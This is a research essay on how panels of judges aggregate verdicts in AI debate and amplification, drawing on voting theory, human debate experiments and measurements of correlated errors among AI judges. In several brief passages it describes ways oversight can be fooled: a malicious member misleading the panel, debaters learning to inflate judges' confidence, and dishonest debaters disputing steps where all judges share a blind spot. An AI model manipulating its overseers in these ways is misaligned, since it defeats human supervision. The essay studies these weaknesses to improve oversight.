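Amplification breaks one hard question into many easier ones. Similarly, in some versions of debate, one debater divides a claim into sub-claims and the other picks one to dispute further. A developer who wants a panel of judges then has to decide where it votes. The panel could vote on every sub-question, or each judge could work through the whole problem alone and the panel could vote once, on the final answers. The accuracy of these two arrangements can differ widely, even with the same judges and the same number of judgments.

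### Small errors over many steps

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-authored the first papers on debate and amplification, pointed out that naive amplification makes an AI less reliable. Suppose an answer combines ten smaller decisions, each bad 1% of the time, and one bad decision ruins the answer. About 10% of answers are then bad, and the error rate grows again in the next round of training. Christiano called the missing step reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually works into one that fails much less often. The basic method is to run several copies of the policy and let them vote.

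Suppose a problem has fifty steps and two possible answers. A judge has an independent 2% chance of error on each step, and any error leads to the wrong answer. The probability that one judge gets all fifty steps right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

If three judges each complete the whole problem and vote on the result, each is right less than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem the majority does worse than a single judge. It is right only 30% of the time. If the three instead vote at every step, which takes the same 150 judgments, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err on it. This has probability 3(0.02)² − 2(0.02)³, or about 0.12%, so all fifty steps are right 94% of the time.

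| Steps | One judge | Three full runs, final vote | Three judges voting at every step | The same, with half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 74% | 98% | 81% |
| 50 | 36% | 30% | 94% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 89% | 36% |

Voting at each step does better because it corrects mistakes before they accumulate. If one judge slips on step 4, another on step 19 and the third on step 33, all three full runs fail. A vote at each step would have corrected all three slips, because the other two judges were right each time. Final voting helps only while a full run is more likely to be right than wrong, which at a 2% error rate per step means up to 34 steps.

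The last column assumes that all three judges make the same mistake on 1% of steps, and that the rest of their errors are independent. Three judges then succeed about 60% of the time over fifty steps, and adding more judges could not raise this above 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. This is still much better than one judge, and better than a final vote among three judges with the same shared errors, which would succeed 39% of the time.

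When errors are independent, the panel can stay small even for very long tasks. With a 2% error rate, eleven judges voting at every step would complete a million steps without a mistake about 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that AI models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks by voting on each of more than a million moves, and made no errors. A few moves took more rounds of voting than the rest, but the models' errors were varied enough for the vote to work. The puzzle is a favourable case, since the position of the disks determines the one correct move.

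A final vote can also lower accuracy in practice. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, a single AI model scored 70.0%, while a majority vote over five of its attempts scored 56.7%. The paper's explanation is that the model was wrong more than half the time on many problems, so voting turned occasional successes into consistent failures. The 2025 competition had only thirty problems, so the drop amounts to four problems.

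### Voting inside the training loop

In amplification, where to vote matters more with every round of training. Suppose each round combines ten decisions and the AI learns the results exactly, so the error rate of one round's answers becomes the error rate of the next round's decisions. Suppose also that the error rate starts at 1% and three independent copies vote. If they vote on each decision, the error rate falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. If they vote only on the finished answers, it rises to 2.6% after one round, 13% after two and 86% after three.

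In Christiano's argument, amplification multiplies the error rate by some constant and a good vote roughly squares it, so the two together lower the error rate if it is small enough to begin with. The argument fails when copies of the model share errors, because voting doesn't square the rate of shared errors. If the copies share half of their 1% error rate, the rate grows to about 5% in one round, even with a vote on every decision. Copies of one AI model are likely to share errors.

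His own scheme uses approval voting rather than a plain majority vote. Three copies of the AI discuss a decision, and each then proposes an action. Each copy approves or rejects each proposal, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The scheme fails if at least two copies are bad, but when each is bad 2% of the time, this happens only about 0.12% of the time. More often, only one of the three is bad. Picking a proposal at random would then leave the overall failure rate at about 2%, so the scheme improves on a single copy only if the good copies can recognise a bad proposal. If they can cut its chance of being picked from one in three to one in ten, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.7%.

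Approvals are needed because good answers can differ. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing at random among the hundred. If the good copies have no way to agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the error rate can't fall below 1%. *DIANOIA* reports a similar result in programming, where many different programs can be correct. Voting over five attempts gained only 2.0 percentage points on one set of coding problems and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions.

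Long tasks add a difficulty that the fifty-step arithmetic leaves out. If three writers each have a sensible but different outline for a report, a vote on the first paragraph commits the group to one writer's outline. If that writer later goes wrong, the other two can't carry on, because they don't know the rest of the outline. Christiano concluded that the copies would need to build a common plan that any of them could continue. He also noted that criticising each other's proposals takes time away from thinking, and that the scheme needs copies of roughly equal ability. One very capable and malicious member could talk the others into a failure too subtle for them to foresee.

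### When a panel contradicts itself

Voting on every part of an argument can also produce verdicts that contradict each other. Legal scholars found this in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the example of a breach of contract case, where the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

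| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the court as a whole accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, and still denies liability. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and applies the law to the result, but wins if it votes on the conclusion.

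List and Pettit proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They consider a group of two or more people judging at least two separate propositions, *P* and *Q*, together with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the judgments already made). No procedure can guarantee collective judgments with the same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

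- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The contract case proves this for three judges. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, which entails two of the propositions it rejected.

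A group can reach consistent verdicts by giving up one of the conditions. It can drop universal domain if its members' views fit a suitable pattern, for instance after discussion. List showed that majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of members can be ordered in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group then always agrees with the member in the middle. Dropping anonymity means letting one member decide, so consistency is a reason to use a single judge. Dropping systematicity means voting on some propositions and deriving the others from the results.

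Amplification with a vote at every step takes this last approach. The panel settles the sub-answers, and nobody votes separately on whether the conclusion is true. But the guarantee of consistency is only as reliable as the rule that combines the sub-answers. In a contract case, that rule comes from the law, whereas combining the risks from ten chapters of a design document takes another judgment, which the panel can get wrong.

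### Premises or conclusion

Consistency doesn't settle which procedure is right more often. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the accuracy of the two using Condorcet's assumptions. Their example is a university department deciding whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires being good enough at both teaching and research. The table applies their formulas, assuming that judges are right about each premise 70% of the time and that each premise is true half the time.

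| Chance of a correct verdict | 3 judges, premises | 3 judges, conclusion | 11 judges, premises | 11 judges, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate deserves tenure | 61.5% | 48.5% | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| Candidate does not | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| All candidates | 80.7% | 80.9% | 92.5% | 86.1% |

The two procedures perform almost equally well overall with three judges, but voting on the premises is clearly better with eleven. A judge recognises a deserving candidate only by being right about both teaching and research, which happens 49% of the time. Because that is below half, a larger panel voting on the conclusion does slightly worse on these candidates. The gap between the two procedures in the first row is also the frequency of the doctrinal paradox for deserving candidates, which is 13% with three judges and 38% with eleven.

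Voting on the conclusion does better at turning down undeserving candidates, partly because a judge's mistakes can cancel out. A judge who wrongly admires a candidate's teaching and wrongly dismisses the research still votes correctly. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the conclusion can be more accurate when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates deserve tenure. If the panel has to be right for the right reasons, voting on the premises always does at least as well. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the model and also favoured voting on the premises when the group wants to get both the reasons and the decision right.

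With amplification, a developer has reason to care whether the sub-answers are right, because the AI learns to answer the sub-questions too, and a wrong sub-answer that did no harm in one problem can lead to a wrong answer in another. The balance between false yeses and false noes may still matter more in some applications. For example, if an AI system is safe to release only when it passes every one of several checks, wrongly calling it safe is the more serious mistake, and judges make that mistake less often when they vote on the conclusion than when they vote on each check separately.

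### One judge can be inconsistent too

The consistency argument for a single judge assumes that the judge's answers to different questions are consistent with one another. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this with six AI judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They used 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge checked every exchange against the rules one at a time, in separate sessions, and then against the whole rulebook at once. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the rulebook, the two methods should give the same verdict.

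Judging rules one at a time and judging them all together often gave different verdicts. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it judged all 57 rules together. Across the six judges, the two methods disagreed on roughly 10–30% of exchanges when the rulebook had two rules and on 40–80% when it had 57. When a judge's view of a rule changed, it was nearly always more lenient with the longer rulebook. With that rulebook, all six were less likely to find a violation of a safety rule that forbids an AI to pursue objectives other than those it was given.

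Some of the growth with rulebook length may again come simply from the number of steps. If a judge raised a false alarm on 2% of separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time. Liao and colleagues had no independent standard for which verdict was correct, so the study shows that the judges contradicted themselves but not that reading the whole rulebook made their verdicts worse.

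When the judges had to list a verdict on every rule before ruling on the whole, their overall ruling almost always followed from the list within a session. A single judge who hears the entire case at once can therefore be consistent in a way that, by List and Pettit's theorem, majority voting cannot guarantee. In amplification, however, the judge or its assistants consider the sub-questions separately, so even a single judge can contradict itself, as a panel can.

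Liao and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the disagreement. Making the judge go through the rules one by one reduced it for three models and increased it for two. Training one judge to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts cut the disagreement rate on new exchanges from 71% to 38%. They also had an AI rewrite the rules to be less ambiguous. The two best versions changed about a fifth of the exchanges from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Both versions added explicit statements of which rules take priority and where exceptions apply, which is close to List and Pettit's advice to decide in advance which propositions govern the others.

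### A panel called only for the disputed step

With debate, a panel could give one verdict instead of voting on all fifty steps. Irving and colleagues explain that the full justification of an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows just one path through it.

Theorists usually model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) made the oracle stochastic, so its answers vary at random. Each query is like asking a person drawn at random from a population. Even if people disagree on the answer, there is a probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters can argue about that probability.

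In one of their examples, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. At each step, the first debater states how likely a person is to say that the study is flawed. The two debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither can control it, and use it with the stated probability to decide whether the study counts as flawed. The second debater can stop the process at any step and dispute the stated probability. The organisers consult people only if this happens. They put that one question to many people, and the first debater wins if the share who say the study is flawed is close enough to the stated probability.

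The final check is thus already a panel, though it measures what share of its members give each answer instead of picking a winning answer. The panel's size grows with the square of a number *K*, which measures how fragile the whole process is, and doesn't depend on how many steps the review had. If every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final outcome shifts by less than *K* times that amount. *K* is low when the process averages many people's answers and very high when it checks whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, since a single changed answer then flips the result.

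A panel whose size doesn't grow can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the panel must measure the share to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million answers under the protocol's formula. Those constants were chosen for the proof and nobody has tuned them for practical use, but even an ordinary poll with that margin of error would need around 350,000 people. A poll with a margin of ten points would need about a hundred. A panel of three or five is too small to tell 70% from 75%, though it can show which answer is more popular when opinion is lopsided.

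The theorem also requires that the process under review give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. With one judge per step, the fifty-step problem falls short at 36%, but taking three votes at every step raises this to 94%. Under the model's assumption that debaters can predict human answers well, they can simulate all those votes themselves, and people would have to answer only the one query in dispute.

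*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also discourages fragile arguments, by letting an opponent win just by showing that an argument is too sensitive to a single mistake. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counts as supporting it must fail to do so, and an opponent who checks one of these at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. If the debater says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and the chance of finding the error could be as low as one in 50. If the claim needs all 99 papers to be right, the chance could be as low as one in 99. Relying on a majority of pieces of evidence protects against isolated errors in the same way as relying on a majority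 of judges.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of the debate and its input a judge has to read. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and they put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. One debater writes out a computation, the other points to one faulty step, and the judge reads the pointer and checks that step. The computation can include a vote, as in one of their proofs, which replaces a randomised judge with a majority vote over a very large number of fixed checking procedures. The debaters write out and dispute the count like any other calculation. Making the computation a thousand times larger adds about ten bits to what the judge reads.

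Those voters are programs that both debaters can run. Nobody can verify a human voter's answer by recalculating it, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues list as an open question how queries about human values would change the total. In the simplest case, three people who vote at each of fifty steps give 150 answers, but they give only three if they vote just on the step that the debaters dispute.

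Judging only the disputed step is less reliable when judges share errors. One judge who makes random errors 2% of the time would rule correctly on that step 98% of the time. But if 1% of steps mislead the whole panel, a fifty-step argument contains at least one such step about 40% of the time, and a dishonest opponent who knows the judges needs only to find and dispute it. The honest side then wins about 60% of the time, the same as when the panel voted on every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can be made to work when the oracle is wrong on some set of questions.

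## Debate experiments with groups of human judges

Whether a panel is more accurate than one judge depends on how often the judges are right and how often they make the same mistakes. Most debate experiments with human judges have measured only how often the judges are right.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could quote short passages from it. A single judge questioned them until ready to decide. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of the time in consultancy, where the judge talks to one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

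The judges differed a good deal in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This gives some support to finding one good judge instead of assembling a panel. However, the top judges' scores overstate their skill, because the judges were ranked by those same scores on only a few debates.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions but had AI models do the arguing. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

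### Several verdicts on the same question

Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each of their 47 test questions in each format and pooled them in an appendix. Carro and colleagues describe earlier debate experiments as relying on one judge per debate, which is true of the headline figures. Adding up the judges' stated confidence in each answer and taking the answer with the higher total raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among three independent judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 96.0% of the time, and a vote among five would be right 98.6% of the time.

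The pooled verdicts were therefore about as accurate as would be expected if the judges' errors were independent, but this is weaker evidence for panels than it looks. There were only 47 questions, so each one changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. The pooled judges also had not always read the same transcript, because in one of the two debate formats each judge could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling cancelled out the mistakes of the judges or those of the honest debaters.

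Their analysis of wrong verdicts suggests that the debaters mattered more. In 67% of the debates that a judge got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had misread or overlooked something. A debate could have both faults. Adding judges who read the same transcript could make up for one judge's oversight, but not for a quotation the debater left out.

In both experiments, the judges had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%. Neither experiment therefore tested a panel whose members start with the same false belief, the case in which panels should do worst according to voting theory.

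### Judges who begin with a false belief

To find judges with opinions, Carro and colleagues wrote a hundred pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Anyone who believes that no supersonic aircraft ever flew reliably will find the false statement more plausible.

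Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most a hundred words per turn. The debaters had no hidden source text to quote from, so the judge often had to weigh one confident assertion against another. The 507 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each participant first gave an opinion on the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges started with the wrong general belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate.

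| Who decides | Number | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People who then talked to each other | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked to two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

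Among the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In a separate consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges' average confidence rose by 16 points.

Everyone in the first three rows gave their second verdict after reading a debate alone and before talking to anyone. The three batches still started as much as 11 points apart, and their gains from the debate ranged from 4 to 16 points, because of who happened to be in each batch and which debates they read. Taken together, the 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of what the debates did for an individual judge than the first batch's 16 points. Any comparison between rows of the table has to allow for this much variation between batches.

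### How much the vote added

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups after the experiment by grouping three people who had read the same debate, drawn from all three batches, and counting their separate verdicts. This is a reasonable way to study independent voting, since independent voters don't meet anyway. The majority was right in 31 of the 72 groups before the debate and in 45 afterwards.

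The statistical test behind this result compares the groups' verdicts before and after the debate, and shows that debate improved them. For their human judges, Carro and colleagues report no direct test of whether a group does better than one person.

Condorcet's formula gives a rough answer. For a panel of three it reduces to

$$P_3=p^2(3-2p)$$

When *p* is near one half, this probability changes about 1.5 times as fast as *p* does. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% switched from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a net improvement of 13.0 percentage points. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.5 gives 19.4 points, the same as the improvement in the majority vote.

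The larger gain from voting is therefore what one would expect if voting magnified the change in individual judges' accuracy. Independent judges who were right 45.4% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards would produce both of the majority's figures, 43.1% and 62.5%. On that reading, voting lowered the groups' accuracy by about two points before the debate, because most of their members were wrong, and raised it by about four points after the debate, so most of the nineteen-point rise came from the debate itself.

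The figure of 62.5% closely fits what independent judges would produce, but with only 72 groups it has a margin of error of about eleven points either way. The judges could therefore have shared a fair number of errors undetected. An experiment would need roughly 2,300 groups and as many single judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points between groups and single judges.

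A group's make-up made a much bigger difference. In half the groups, most members started with the true general belief, and these groups were right 83% of the time after the debate. In the other half, most members started with the false belief. Debate raised these groups' accuracy from 19% to 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers chose the even split between the two kinds of group, and a developer could not count on having one. Among the single judges, those who began with the true belief were right 70% of the time after the debate, and those who began with the false belief were right 44% of the time. If these rates held for any mix of people, average accuracy would fall below one half on topics where more than about 78% of the public starts out wrong. On such topics, a panel drawn at random would do worse than one person drawn at random. A developer could avoid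 this by choosing panel members with different starting beliefs, but would first have to know which beliefs divide people on the question.

### Counting confident verdicts for more

The confidence-weighted vote had the highest accuracy in the table, at 65.3%. It was right in 47 groups after the debate, compared with 45 for the plain majority. It also led by two groups before the debate, so accuracy rose by the same amount with both methods. The experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

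Weighting votes by confidence can rarely change the verdict in a group of three, because a lone dissenter wins only if their confidence exceeds the other two judges' combined. A judge who reports 95 gets only 1.6 times the weight of one who reports 60, whereas the optimal log-odds weights would make the ratio about 7 to 1 if both numbers were accurate probabilities.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust at all. In a pooled sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 brought accuracy to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The verdicts below that cut-off must have been right about 56% of the time, so they still contained some information. With the same method, the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were much more accurate. They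 gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

The idea that people can pool their judgments by comparing confidence owes much to *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). In the experiment, as described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, two partners each saw two displays of six striped patches, lasting 85 milliseconds each, and separately said which display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

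Partners with similar eyesight did better together than the better of the two did alone. Partners with very different eyesight did worse than the better one. Bahrami and colleagues explained both results with a model in which each person accurately reports how sure he or she is, and the pair follows whoever is surer. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how sensitive the partners are to differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

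$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Two equally sensitive partners are together about 41% more sensitive than either one alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. Below that, the pair would do better to ignore the weaker partner, but it still takes that partner's confidence at face value. The model therefore supports using panels of roughly equal judges and, where one judge is far better than the rest, using that judge alone or giving the others less weight.

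The partners may not need to talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained the same benefit from pairs who never interacted by taking the more confident member's answer to each question. But on questions that most participants got wrong, this rule did worse than the better member of the pair. Koriat's explanation is that confidence depends on how widely an answer is shared rather than whether it is correct, so when most people make the same mistake, those who make it tend to be the most confident.

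This is a serious problem for confidence-weighted panels in debate. The 75% accuracy of confident verdicts is an average over all the debates in the sample. On a debate that misled most of its judges, a confidence filter may keep the wrong verdicts and discard correct ones given with less confidence. Debaters in training could also learn to raise judges' confidence directly. The consultants in Carro and colleagues' experiment raised judges' confidence without making them more accurate, even though they hadn't been trained to do so.

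### Discussion after the debate

After giving their second verdict, 127 of the participants joined an online chat room with one to three other people. A coordinator opened the conversation, encouraged everybody to take part and closed it after three to ten minutes. Each participant then gave a final verdict. Seven people switched from the right statement to the wrong one and six switched the other way, so accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

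So few people changed their minds that the experiment can't rule out a real effect of about five points in either direction. It also measured whether individuals improved, not whether a group's joint decision would be better than a vote among its members.

In the mixed groups, one person exchanged short messages with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned one of the two statements to defend. For the human judge, this was closer to a second debate than to a joint deliberation. Nine people switched to the correct statement and six switched away from it, which raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement at any stage for these participants, so the small rise could be due to chance.

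These results are surprising compared with those of the study on which Carro and colleagues modelled their chat rooms. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested an audience of 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave everyone twenty seconds to write down each estimate. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

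People's individual errors fell by 31% on average after the discussions. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. Answering a second time wasn't enough to explain the improvement, because on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's revised answers reduced the error by less than 3%.

Navajas and colleagues also tested whether a simple rule for combining individual answers could explain the groups' accuracy. They simulated seven such rules, including taking the median, following the most confident member and weighting answers by confidence. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a follow-up with a hundred students, participants said they had reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

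A single group, however, was no more accurate than the plain average of five people who had not talked. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart, so their errors cancelled out better in the average. When Navajas and colleagues took one person's revised estimate from each of several groups, instead of everyone's from a few, the error fell by a further 26%.

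### Why discussion helped there and not here

The most likely reason is that the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had little left to tell each other. The people in Buenos Aires had heard no arguments before they talked. One might know how tall a storey is, and another might remember seeing the tower next to a building of known height. In the visual experiment, the partners saw the same display, but each had a separate and partly random impression of it, so a second opinion added information. The debate judges had all just read the same six statements, in which a capable AI model argued for each side. The debaters had probably already supplied most of the useful reasoning that a discussion among the judges might have produced.

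Like the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, the debate judges shared nearly all their evidence. Some had relevant knowledge of their own, but the researchers had chosen topics that few people know much about.

The type of question probably matters too. If one person guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 200 metres tall and another guesses 450, both are wrong, but the midpoint is close to the truth. People choosing between two statements can't compromise like this, so discussion can improve a room's accuracy only if those who are right persuade those who are wrong more often than the reverse. In the chat rooms, the two happened about equally often.

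Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups, while Carro and colleagues compared individuals before and after one conversation. If Carro and colleagues had asked several groups to discuss each debate and then taken a vote across the groups, discussion might have looked better. It might also have looked worse, because the benefit in Buenos Aires depended on groups' answers shifting in different directions, and groups that have all read the same persuasive falsehood may shift the same way.

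The debate experiment does not directly support any of these explanations, since it did not vary what the judges knew before they talked. A developer could test the first one by having each judge in a group read a different debate on the same question. If shared evidence is the obstacle, discussion should start to help once the judges have something new to tell each other. Recording each judge's verdict and confidence before the discussion would be sensible. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), partners who make repeated decisions together tend to drift towards the same level of confidence, which makes their ratings less useful for deciding whom to believe.

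## Measurements of shared errors among AI judges

The debate experiments with human judges collected too few verdicts on each question to show how often judges make the same mistakes. AI judges are easier to study, because a researcher can cheaply put the same thousand questions to dozens of models. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and all found that the models' errors overlap a great deal. The groups mostly tested short judgments made without a debate, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which of two replies is better.

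### Nine judges with two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Two of the three main question sets, MNLI and SNLI, present a pair of sentences and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The third, AlphaNLI, gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened in between. Other researchers had collected 100 human answers to every question, and Kohli counted the most common answer as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 questions from each set, in equal parts from those with low, medium and high disagreement among people.

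Kohli computed the correlation between the judges' errors for each of the 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for effective votes, nine judges with that average correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges have 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent.

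To find out how much accuracy this costs, Kohli simulated a panel of the same judges with independent errors. The simulation used each judge's habits, such as how often it answers "contradiction" when the right answer is "neither", measured separately for questions with low, medium and high human disagreement. It drew each judge's vote at random from those frequencies and took the majority. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, while the real one was right 72.0% of the time. (Condorcet's formula for two answers would give about 87% for nine judges of this average accuracy. The simulated figure is higher because with three possible answers the wrong votes can split.)

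| Question set | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last row shows a further test, in which the judges chose the better of two AI replies. The panel beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.5 on AlphaNLI. For six of the nine judges, Kohli found that removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate on MNLI.

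Other ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% but lowered it on MNLI. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. At best, these two methods closed 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

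Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The experiment does not establish this, because the effective number of votes doesn't limit what a more sophisticated rule can achieve. In Balasubramanian and colleagues' tests, the Ising rule, which models how judges' votes depend on one another, did much better than a simple majority. Kohli did not try a rule of that kind.

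### When the right answer is what most people said

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions had an answer that at least 80% of people chose. If 45 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, a judge who picks the second is counted as wrong, and nine judges who all pick it are counted as sharing an error. Of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" answer.

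Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 clearer questions, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where each question has a fixed correct answer, they had 1.99.

Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people by randomly drawing ten of the hundred human answers to each question. Ten people had 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. These figures imply error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the AI judges.

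This comparison favors people, because the correct answer is defined as the one most of them chose. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading counts as correct and an AI judge that reads it properly counts as wrong. People may be less independent on questions whose answers aren't set by majority vote, especially when many of them start with the same false belief, as in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

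Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a measure that does not require a correct answer. They put the same three kinds of question to 32 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and compared how the models' answers split with how the hundred people's did. A random sample of those people tends to match the full hundred more closely as it grows, so the models' match can be expressed as a number of people. The 32 models together matched the human split about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. When they counted right and wrong answers as Kohli had, they again found about two effective votes. A third measure, of how varied the models' errors were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. A panel's effective size therefore depends on whether a developer wants correct verdicts, a picture of human opinion or a variety of mistakes.

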